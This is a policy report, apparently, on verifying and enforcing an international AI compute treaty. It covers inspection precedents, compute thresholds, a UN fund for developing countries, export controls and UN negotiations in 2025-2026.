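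Money alone might not solve the problem. The Trump administration requested a 2027 budget of $450 million for the US export-control bureau, about three times what the IAEA spends on safeguards. Avellar and Grunewald think the bureau would still be short of resources, and they want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. The bureau covers many goods besides chips, but it has the advantage of working for a single government.

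| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Declared nuclear material and sites | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Access elsewhere | Short-notice visits in states that have accepted an additional protocol | "Challenge inspections" anywhere at a member's request, unless three quarters of the Executive Council object |
| Main success | Found traces of undeclared nuclear work | Verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles |
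| Main weakness | Depends on the state to let inspectors in | No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection |

The IAEA and the OPCW are better at confirming declarations than at finding what states leave out. An IAEA statement reposted by Energy Jobline (2025) shows that, for 92 states, the agency could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether 61 of them had undeclared material, and the other 31 had not accepted the additional protocol. The OPCW oversaw the elimination of every chemical weapons stockpile its members declared, but its investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 and declaring its arsenal.

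Iran shows what inspectors can find and how quickly they can lose access. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA visited three undeclared places and found man-made uranium particles, which it spent years asking Iran to explain. After the military attacks of June 2025, the agency insisted that Iran's safeguards agreement "could not be suspended under any circumstances", according to an IAEA (2025) report. By November its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the director general told the board in an IAEA (2025) statement. Then the conflict stopped all field inspections in February 2026. In June the IAEA (2026) reported only one visit since then, to a nuclear power plant. A compute treaty could give inspectors equally strong rights on paper, but they could use those rights only as far as the host state let them.

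### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States, China and the three other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer, and the IAEA does most of its work in other countries. A compute inspectorate would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, so the OPCW, which inspected American and Russian chemical weapons plants, is the better precedent. Yet when Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and required a warrant if a site's owner did not consent.

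Commercial secrets are also at greater risk in data centres than in chemical plants. The OPCW deals with private companies and keeps their declarations in a confidential registry, which is a useful precedent for handling chip counts and FLOP totals. But while an inspector at a chemical plant might learn its layout, one at a data centre might be able to copy the files that make up a finished model, and so take the product itself. Developers will strongly resist any inspection that brings outsiders near those files, with some justification.

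Nuclear material is easier to inspect than AI computing because it has few uses, emits radiation, and leaves particles behind when handled. AI chips are used mostly for ordinary work, and a completed training run leaves no physical residue. Most of the evidence is in the operator's own logs, which is why much of the research concerns independent records of power use and network traffic.

Inspections are also harder because the building, the chips and the model may belong to different companies, some of them foreign. An inspector needs cooperation from several of them, and the host government may have little influence over the foreign ones. Governments would have to require by law that contracts for large amounts of compute allow inspections.

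### Settling a dispute and responding to a breach

The state in the example must still explain 6,000 missing chips. Suppose it says that 3,500 are in a warehouse, that a company sold 1,500 to a neighbouring country, and that 1,000 broke and were scrapped. Inspectors count the chips in the warehouse, and the neighbour's declaration lists the 1,500 serial numbers, but nobody can find proof that the last 1,000 were scrapped.

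On their own, 1,000 untraced chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If a treaty set its threshold there, the parties could reasonably close the case, ask for better disposal records and check again next year. The same chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 29 days, so under a ban at that level the parties would have to investigate. Some discrepancies of this kind will remain however careful the inspectors are, so the treaty should state in advance how many untraced chips would trigger an investigation.

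The inspectors should report what they found and how certain they are, and leave the verdict to a council of member states, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. Refusing to admit inspectors should itself count as a breach, because otherwise a state with something to hide would do better to keep them out.

If the council finds a breach, it can demand a correction by a certain date and suspend the state's voting rights. Under both the nuclear and chemical treaties, further enforcement goes through the UN Security Council, the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, which unanimously imposed sanctions that December. This worked because none of the five permanent members wanted to protect Iran's nuclear programme. In 2017, Russia wanted to protect Syria, so it vetoed the renewal of the team investigating who had carried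 out chemical attacks there, and the team closed.

The United States and China, where most large training runs take place, are the most likely subjects of a serious complaint about compute, and either could veto any sanctions resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. Referral to the Council could therefore work against a smaller state that let a developer train in secret, provided that neither the United States nor China was behind the project, but not against either of those two countries.

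Negotiators can get around a veto by making the penalty automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. They returned this way in September 2025, although Russia and China disputed that this was valid. A compute treaty could similarly halt chip shipments to a state in breach until the parties voted to resume them. That would hurt any country that imports its chips, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them, and China already faces American chip restrictions.

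If one of the two largest holders of compute broke a treaty, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. That threat has some force, because each would join only if it valued the other's restraint, but carrying it out can easily destroy the agreement. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It withdrew in 2019, and nothing replaced the treaty. A compute treaty could include a smaller penalty for, for instance, shutting out inspectors for 60 days. The other parties could withhold their own declarations and inspections from the violator until it let inspectors back in, while the limits on training stayed in force for everyone.

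## What countries without large compute would gain

Most UN members would have almost nothing to declare under a compute treaty. They struggle to get enough compute, so a proposal to limit it seems to them to address someone else's problem. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Gill and Dhar describe two engineers working on the same crop forecasts for West Africa. The one in London can try a new version every thirty minutes, while the one in Lagos may wait days between attempts. Gill is the UN's technology envoy and has an institutional interest in the subject, but the gap is real. A personal newsletter, reamby's *Let’s Talk About Africa and AI Compute*, puts Africa's share of the world's AI compute below 1% and the total capacity of its data centres, including those not used for AI, at about 360 megawatts. The Colossus supercomputer alone needed about 300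 megawatts.

### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually negotiates alongside China at the UN. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from May, asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to computing resources, data and models, as well as predictable financing and technology transfer on fair terms. A second *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in Geneva that July, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and warned that "governance alone is not enough".

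Others go further. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run in Geneva, asks in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for mandatory technology transfer and for these countries to have a substantive part in setting safety standards. According to CADE, civil society groups from the global South proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose machines many countries share. It would have a central hub and a network of research centres to offer public compute.

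In its May statement the G77 also warned that measures restricting technology flows "risk widening the AI divide". The warning most obviously applies to American export controls, but the same reasoning applies to a strict compute threshold. The strictest draft treaty would ban new models above 10²⁴ FLOP but allow continued use of the dozens that American and Chinese companies already have. A developer in Senegal could download some of these models but could never lawfully train one of its own, so the treaty would make today's inequality permanent. A threshold that triggers regulation instead of a ban is much less objectionable because it prohibits nothing, although a Senegalese company that reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 2035 would still face duties that the first companies to reach that level did not.

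China's alignment with the G77 complicates this position. Its ambassador in Geneva told the Dialogue to focus on capacity-building and spoke of digital sovereignty, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), and most of the G77 would agree. But China has far more compute than the G77 countries, and it gains more than Senegal does when the bloc criticises export controls.

In its May statement, the G77 said that AI should be "verifiable" and that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks. A delegation that wants binding rules, such as mandatory reporting, can quote both points to governments that have already endorsed them.

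### Exposure to systems they cannot inspect

The best argument for these countries to support limits is that they bear the risks of large models they have no control over. The United Nations Panel finds in its preliminary report that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, partly because models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. For example, safeguards designed around American habits may not detect a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

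Poorer countries also have fewer people who can respond when something goes wrong. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites Gill's figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, allAfrica reports. Barbados can't stop a company from training such an agent, but a treaty that made the company test it first would cost Barbados very little.

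Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier.

However, many of these governments worry about different harms. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives the examples of credit scoring that excludes informal workers and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms, and so can a much smaller model. A threshold on training compute would not prevent them or fix a bad welfare algorithm, so it would be an overstatement to tell an African delegation that the threshold will protect its citizens from AI.

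A treaty could still help with some of this if it gave every party a right to information. Orembo reports that Costa Rica's science minister said at the Geneva Dialogue that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about its risks. Developers above the threshold could send their test results to all parties and let public institutes test the models in local languages. Testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so a country could use this right with a few rented chips.

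### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every state forgoes nuclear weapons, while five may keep them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can qualify. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help others develop it to do so, with due consideration for developing regions. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

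Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, but Article IV sets no amount for the help they are promised in return. Much of that help goes through the IAEA's technical cooperation fund, for which governments have recently set a voluntary target of a little under €100 million a year. Spread over some 150 countries, that is well under €1 million each. The fund pays for useful things like radiotherapy equipment and pest control, but few of the recipients have ever built a power reactor.

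Exporters then added conditions of their own. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and to whom. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition, although India has never joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons could reasonably doubt that they had gained anything India had not.

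President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and American pressure explain part of the difference, so it is hard to say how much the promise of access contributed. Article IV is mostly a warning as a model for compute, because its drafters promised access without providing a budget or requiring any particular exporter to sell.

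### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol made a better offer on the second attempt. The 1987 text gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per person. China and India, which both expected to make far more refrigerators, stayed out. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

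The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and neither group can outvote the other. Donors have contributed roughly $5 billion since 1991, and the budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million. Under Article 5, a developing country that can't comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the other parties, who then meet to decide what to do. Until that meeting, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

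Developing countries froze their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, in 1999, halved it by 2005 and ended nearly all of it by 2010. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

The ozone bargain worked because donors needed the cuts they paid for in China and India, where factories could have cancelled out the cuts made everywhere else. Most developing countries have no comparable training runs to give up, so the United States and China would gain less from their restraint on compute than donors gained from limits on those factories. Developing countries can promise to report large data centres on their territory and to refuse developers trying to avoid the rules at home. Those promises have some value, since a 10,000-chip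 site needs only about 10 megawatts and could be almost anywhere with reliable power.

Copying the ten-year delay would be a mistake. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it will be nearly ten million times as large after ten years. Exempt countries would also attract developers who wanted to avoid the treaty. Developing countries could instead have two extra years to set up their reporting. The delay would apply only to developers based there, not to foreign companies that rented data centres there.

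### What is on offer, and who has paid

Guterres set out his proposal for a Global Fund for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable power and internet and few people with AI skills, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. They would then have some basic computing equipment in universities or ministries, a small pool of trained staff and usually a national strategy.

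By February 2026 Guterres was asking for the full $3 billion. In a speech printed by the Daily Tribune (2026), he described this as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies. No donor has publicly committed money to the fund. The hosts' declaration from Bridgetown seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Berliner Zeitung reports that it names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments. The United Nations' tracker for the Global Digital Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists an AI financing milestone as completed, but that milestone is the delivery of Guterres's report.

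The Bridgetown participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together on the pools, which would give each country a basic level of computing power.

The UN-supported network of AI centres opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026), and had 27 centres in five regions by November (WAM, 2026). The first 14 countries to nominate institutions included Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Members pool expertise, computing capacity, datasets and models, according to *AI capacity building* by HIIG, a Berlin institute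 that joined later. The network can therefore share what its members have, but it does not supply new chips on a large scale.

Larger sums have come from national governments and companies. India is making more than 38,000 GPUs available at subsidised prices and has proposed a shared-access platform called Maitri, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Nvidia and Cassava Technologies have announced a roughly $700 million plan to install thousands of GPUs, starting in South Africa. African leaders promised a $60 billion fund in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. Guterres noted that several such announcements lacked an identified source of funding. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from any of the recent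 announcements.

### What $3 billion would buy

Nvidia doesn't publish prices, so any conversion into chips is rough. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at about $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 each including servers and networking. At that price,

$3 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 86,000 chips,

or 43% of Colossus as it stood in March 2025. Newer chips are about two and a half times as fast and cost perhaps half as much again. If so, the fund could buy about 57,000 of them in late 2026, equal to some 140,000 of the older ones, which is still less than one large cluster from early 2025. The lower figure is the better guide, because the fund would also have to pay for buildings, staff and training.

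Stanford HAI estimates world capacity at 17.1 million chips of the older type, so the fund's 86,000 would add half a percent. At the growth rate it reports, the world adds that many in less than two days. At one megawatt per 1,000 chips, the fund's chips would also need 86 megawatts of electricity, about a quarter of the newsletter's figure for all of Africa's data centres. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $75 million a year, which someone would have to keep paying after the initial $3 billion was spent.

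Half a percent is still a great deal for the researcher in Lagos. She needs only a few dozen chips for a week to adapt an existing model to Yoruba or to local rainfall data.

### Would shared compute spread what a treaty limits?

People who want strict limits can object that a fund for chips would spread the capability the treaty is meant to contain. The usual reply is that pools of this size are too small to matter. The table can be used to check that reply. It assumes that the fund spends everything on the chip used throughout this report, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation. The 92 countries in the last row are those the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states.

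| How the fund divides its chips | Chips in each place | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 86,000 | 8 hours | 3.4 days | 34 days |
| Five regional pools | 17,200 | 40 hours | 17 days | 168 days |
| Equal shares for 92 vulnerable countries | 930 | 31 days | 311 days | 8.5 years |

The reply, as usually stated, is wrong. A regional pool training one model would cross the European threshold in 17 days and the American ones in under six months. Its top speed of 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is above the level at which *A Narrow Path* would ban a cluster. Even a single country's 930 chips would need a licence under that proposal, and could reach the limit set by the strictest proposed ban in a month. India's 38,000 GPUs could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 76 days if they were all of this type and in one cluster.

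The reply works much better for a pool that many people share, because the allocation rule then matters more than the size of the pool. If each user were limited to 500 chips for 30 days, the largest job would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below every strict threshold proposed so far. Users could try to get around the limit by combining their allocations, so the pool's operators would have to count all the compute that goes into one model, as in the sample threshold article.

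A host government could also seize the machines. Splitting a pool across several countries would make this less rewarding, because 3,000 seized chips would need 96 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other members would notice within hours that they had lost access.

Better algorithms weaken the allocation rule over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a job of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could in four years train a model that would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, roughly the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can already download. The pools would spread capabilities that are several years old, which should worry only those who think such models are already too dangerous to be available.

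Misuse of existing models is a more immediate concern. The Panel points out that people can remove a downloadable model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that the original developer can't see or stop them. But fine-tuning with 10²⁰ FLOP takes one chip about three days, so someone who wants to do this doesn't need a UN pool, and one that checks identities and keeps logs would be a poor choice.

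### Export controls and the bargain

The fund could raise all its money and still fail to get chips, because the US government decides where most of them may go. Since 2023 it has required licences for advanced chips bound for countries under American arms embargoes, which include some of the poorest, such as Somalia and South Sudan. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A pool of 17,200 chips would have fitted under that cap, so even a strict American policy could leave room for the fund. Developing countries understandably remember that the US government was prepared to limit their chips without consulting them.

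China has nominated an institution to the UN network, which creates a harder problem. The US no longer lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, so if the network's members share a pool of American chips, the US government will ask who in China can use them. It could refuse the licences or insist on excluding Chinese users. The G77, which negotiates at the UN as "the G77 and China", would find it awkward to accept a pool that excluded China. Chinese centres could contribute their own chips to the network and not use the American ones, but that would repeat on a small scale the division into two camps that many governments want to avoid.

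Easing export controls is also the most valuable thing the United States can offer. It could promise quick licensing decisions, with a presumption of approval, for pools that meet agreed conditions. It has some commercial reason to do so, since a 2025 executive order promotes exports of complete American AI systems, and a country that builds its first AI centre on Nvidia chips will probably buy more. The nuclear precedent suggests putting this specific promise in the treaty, because a general right of access gave countries little protection when suppliers later changed their terms.

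### Access in return for reports

Guterres suggests releasing the fund's money as countries reach agreed targets. He takes the idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. His targets concern AI capacity, but they could also include reporting on compute. A host government would register the chips' serial numbers before delivery, and the pool's managers would report every large job once a year. A late report would delay the next payment. Existing users, such as hospital researchers, should keep their access because they aren't responsible for a ministry's delay.

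Reporting compute use would take little extra work, because a shared machine already needs software that records who used which chips and for how long. Those records would supply most of what a compute report needs. Gill and Dhar want shared AI infrastructure modelled on the computing grid that serves CERN, which links 170 centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists access to its data. They credit the grid's success to sustained investment in protocols, authentication and governance as well as hardware.

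Governments would still need someone to check and send the figures. The ozone fund pays for a small office in nearly every developing country to do this kind of work. Paying two officials $100,000 a year each in each of the 92 vulnerable countries would cost about $18 million a year, or 0.6% of $3 billion.

The conditions would look unfair if they applied only to recipients. Rwanda would have to account for 930 chips while an American company with a million reported nothing, and the G77 would rightly refuse. The pools should therefore use the same reporting form as the largest developers, and should not have to report before they do. Since the US government is reluctant to accept such a form, this could delay mandatory reporting for years. Meanwhile, the pools could report voluntarily, which would at least test the form.

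A treaty article on access might read as follows.

1. Contributing Parties shall provide [$3 billion] over four years for shared computing, training and the testing of AI models in developing countries.
2. A shared pool shall register its chips, report each year every job above 10²³ operations, and allow no model to exceed 10²⁴ operations without the consent of the national authority.
3. A Party that controls exports of AI chips shall decide on a pool's application within 60 days. It shall approve the application if the pool complies with paragraph 2, or publish its reasons for refusing.
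4. A developing country's reporting duties begin 12 months after it receives its first payment, but not before those of the Parties with the most compute. If payments stop, it may notify the Parties, and no compliance procedure shall begin against it until they have met.
5. Developers above the threshold shall give all Parties the results of the required tests, and shall allow public institutes to test their models in local languages.

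Donors will probably bracket the sum in paragraph 1 as not yet agreed, and the United States will resist paragraph 3 because it would have to justify refusals in public. Paragraph 5 needs no new fund or export licence, and it may be worth more than 930 chips to a country the size of Barbados.

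## Getting a text adopted, and where agreement breaks down

A promise of access can win support for a compute proposal, but governments still have to adopt it. In November 2026 they finished two negotiations on AI within four days. In Geneva, talks on autonomous weapons required every state's consent and ended with an agreement to keep talking. In New York, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft by vote, over American and European objections. A compute proposal could run into either problem, stalling where every state must consent or passing by vote without the support of key governments.

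### A divided vote in New York

The Russian draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, went to the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions for the Assembly. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) cites the Russian mission as saying the vote took place on 24 November, and reports that the draft's title mentions support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Published accounts of the draft mention no compute threshold or duty to report training runs.

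The UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, but the UN press release gives 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The UN's figure fits better with the rest of the meeting, since it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms.

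China, India, Brazil and Egypt voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). But the majority was thin. The 79 yes votes came from fewer than half of the UN's members and made up 58% of the votes that counted, short of the two thirds that the Charter requires on important questions. The G77 has more than 130 members, so over 50 of them did not vote for a text that included several of the group's demands. The United States, which hosts 75% of the known compute, voted against, so the 79 supporters host at most a quarter of it.

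The plenary was not due to vote on the resolution until December 2026, although some news outlets ran headlines saying the UN had already adopted it. The draft should pass there by a similar margin unless Russia changes it or governments change their minds.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them all equally, according to EconoTimes. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Western resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development assistance. He was defending his own draft, but rich and poor countries often disagree on these issues at the UN.

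Most of the other reported objections concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada said its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom complained that the text lacked consensus, which was true of nearly all the texts the committee approved, since 12 of the 13 went to a recorded vote.

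If all 27 EU members voted no, they and the three countries Canada spoke for cast 30 of the 57 votes against, and their stated objection was to when and where Russia had raised the subject. Chumakov called such arguments tricks to delay decisions, and some governments may not have wanted to vote for a Russian text. A sponsor can find out whether a delegation has other objections by offering to fix the procedure, for example by removing the paragraphs that touch the other process or waiting until after the May 2027 Dialogue, and seeing whether the delegation still refuses.

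Two smaller interventions are more useful to anyone drafting a compute text. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. Travel funds for a few dozen delegations would cost very little compared with a $3 billion chip fund, and might have won Russia some votes.

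### How the 2025 resolution avoided a vote

Resolution 79/325, which set up the Panel and the Dialogue, had passed in August 2025 without a vote. The subject and most of the governments' interests were the same, but the process was very different. Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks on behalf of the whole Assembly, and neither has large amounts of compute or a dispute with countries that do.

Negotiators also gave up a proposed "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would have met twice a year. It appeared in an early revision of the resolution. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the plenary would have discussed the Panel's work, elected ten members of the committee that chose the panellists, and set the date and place of each Dialogue. The next version, from June 2025, had fewer details about both the Panel and the Dialogue, according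 to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The adopted resolution contains no such plenary, though a delegation with a compute proposal would now want a standing body of governments like it.

By 17 July the co-facilitators, Costa Rican ambassador Chan Valverde and her Spanish colleague, had reached a fourth revision. They placed it under a "silence procedure" until one o'clock the next afternoon, which meant the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected in writing before then (Chan Valverde, 2025). The procedure makes objecting slightly embarrassing, because a government has to do so under its own name. It works only once the hard bargaining is over, since a delegation with a serious problem will object anyway.

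Governments interpreted the consensus differently from the start. According to the UN record of the adoption, the European Union said it sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities, above all capacity-building. Fifteen months later, Russia wrote a draft around the demands that the G77 felt it had not fully won.

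The American position hardened sooner. The United States had let the resolution through, but in February 2026 it asked for a vote on the Panel's members. AP (2026) quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel along with Russia and China, which left the United States nearly alone. In November, 56 states sided with it. The American view of the UN had not changed in between. America's allies would back a process they had helped to design, but not one that Russia had added on its own.

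### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They set up a group of government experts in 2016 and endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019, including that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons. At the treaty's review conference in 2021, many states wanted to begin negotiating binding rules, but Russia, the United States and India were among those that did not, so the conference only extended the discussions. In March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the expert group's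 agenda, and the group had to start its session informally.

In 2023 the parties agreed that the experts would formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and finish by 2026. Everyone could accept this wording because supporters of a treaty could still hope for one, while opponents could hope for another list of principles. The agreement allowed three years of work on a text without resolving the main disagreement.

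The parties met again for a week in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to open negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The conference agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*), but did not commit to binding rules. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

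Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Her praise has some basis, because diplomats sometimes use "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty, not just listing its elements. But the word "possible" allows any party to argue in 2028 that no accord is needed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

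Under the consensus rule, opponents could stall a treaty by refusing one verb at a time, leaving the other states to choose between a weaker verb and no mandate at all. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the same subject in 2023, only five states were against. This kind of delay would be even more harmful in negotiations on compute than in Geneva, because at fivefold annual growth the largest training run becomes 25 times as large in the two years the conference has set for its work.

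### What Washington and Beijing want from the UN

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, the chair, argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI spreads expertise that people can misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

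The United States therefore objects to the UN making rules, whatever they contain, and its voting record supports this. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one a year later. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American complaint that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States, France and Russia also opposed a text on the dangers of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which passed the disarmament committee by 118 votes to 9, according to the UN record. Trump took the same position in November 2026 when he rejected "globalist regulation." Softer wording alone would not overcome this objection if a compute proposal gave the UN final authority.

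China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position in the Security Council. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* reports that he called for limits and close cooperation on safety and accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. China then voted for the Russian draft in November.

China does support UN-led rules, but it has given up little for them so far. In the General Assembly it usually votes with a large bloc of developing countries, and a rule on the largest training runs would at present restrict more American companies than Chinese ones. China has also reportedly rejected a slowdown in AI development. It may therefore support a UN role, shared standards and wider access, but vote against a strict threshold or inspectors in its own data centres. A delegation should ask Chinese diplomats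 early whether their companies would fill in a reporting form, since this can't be inferred from general statements about the UN's central role.

The two governments have different red lines. Washington might accept a precise reporting method that no UN body controls, while Beijing would probably prefer a UN body with few intrusive powers. The overlap is small, but it includes the ITU counting method and the nationally held reporting forms suggested earlier.

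### One state blocks

Trouble reaching agreement usually starts with procedure. A state that expects to lose on substance disputes the agenda, the list of observers or the length of the session, as Russia did in 2022. Another sign is a delegation that asks for phrases such as "without prejudging the outcome" in every document. One such request is normal caution, but a delegation that keeps making them and offers no wording of its own probably doesn't want a text.

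Negotiators have the most influence over adoption when they choose the voting rules, before the talks begin. They can require consensus on the first attempt and allow a two-thirds vote if that fails. The United States and China would probably resist such a rule, but arguing about voting in general is easier than arguing about a compute threshold that a country is already blocking.

If the rules do require consensus, the sponsors should have another forum ready. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The sponsors had a complete text and had counted their votes, so they could take it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. In Geneva, Nakamitsu urged states to start thinking at once about how to get the strongest possible instrument on autonomous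 weapons, and the Assembly is one place they could try.

The remedy works less well when the treaty needs the blocking state. India blocked the nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1996, and the Assembly adopted it anyway, by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it, and India has never signed. A compute treaty that needed both American and Chinese ratification would give each country the same power to block it after adoption. It is better to let the treaty enter into force with a modest number of parties and delay only the duties that make no sense without the United States and China.

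### A majority adopts it without the compute

In the General Assembly, the danger is that a text passes easily but changes nothing in the data centres. Requests for separate votes on single paragraphs are an early sign that agreement is breaking down. The UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality* records that the committee's 2024 digital resolution passed as a whole without a vote, but only after disputed amendments and votes on parts of it. In November 2025 the United States and Argentina voted against a digital text in the same committee and Israel abstained, according to the UN list of votes. A year later, 57 states opposed the Russian draft. The paragraph votes came before this opposition, though the texts were different and the Russian one would have been divisive in any year.

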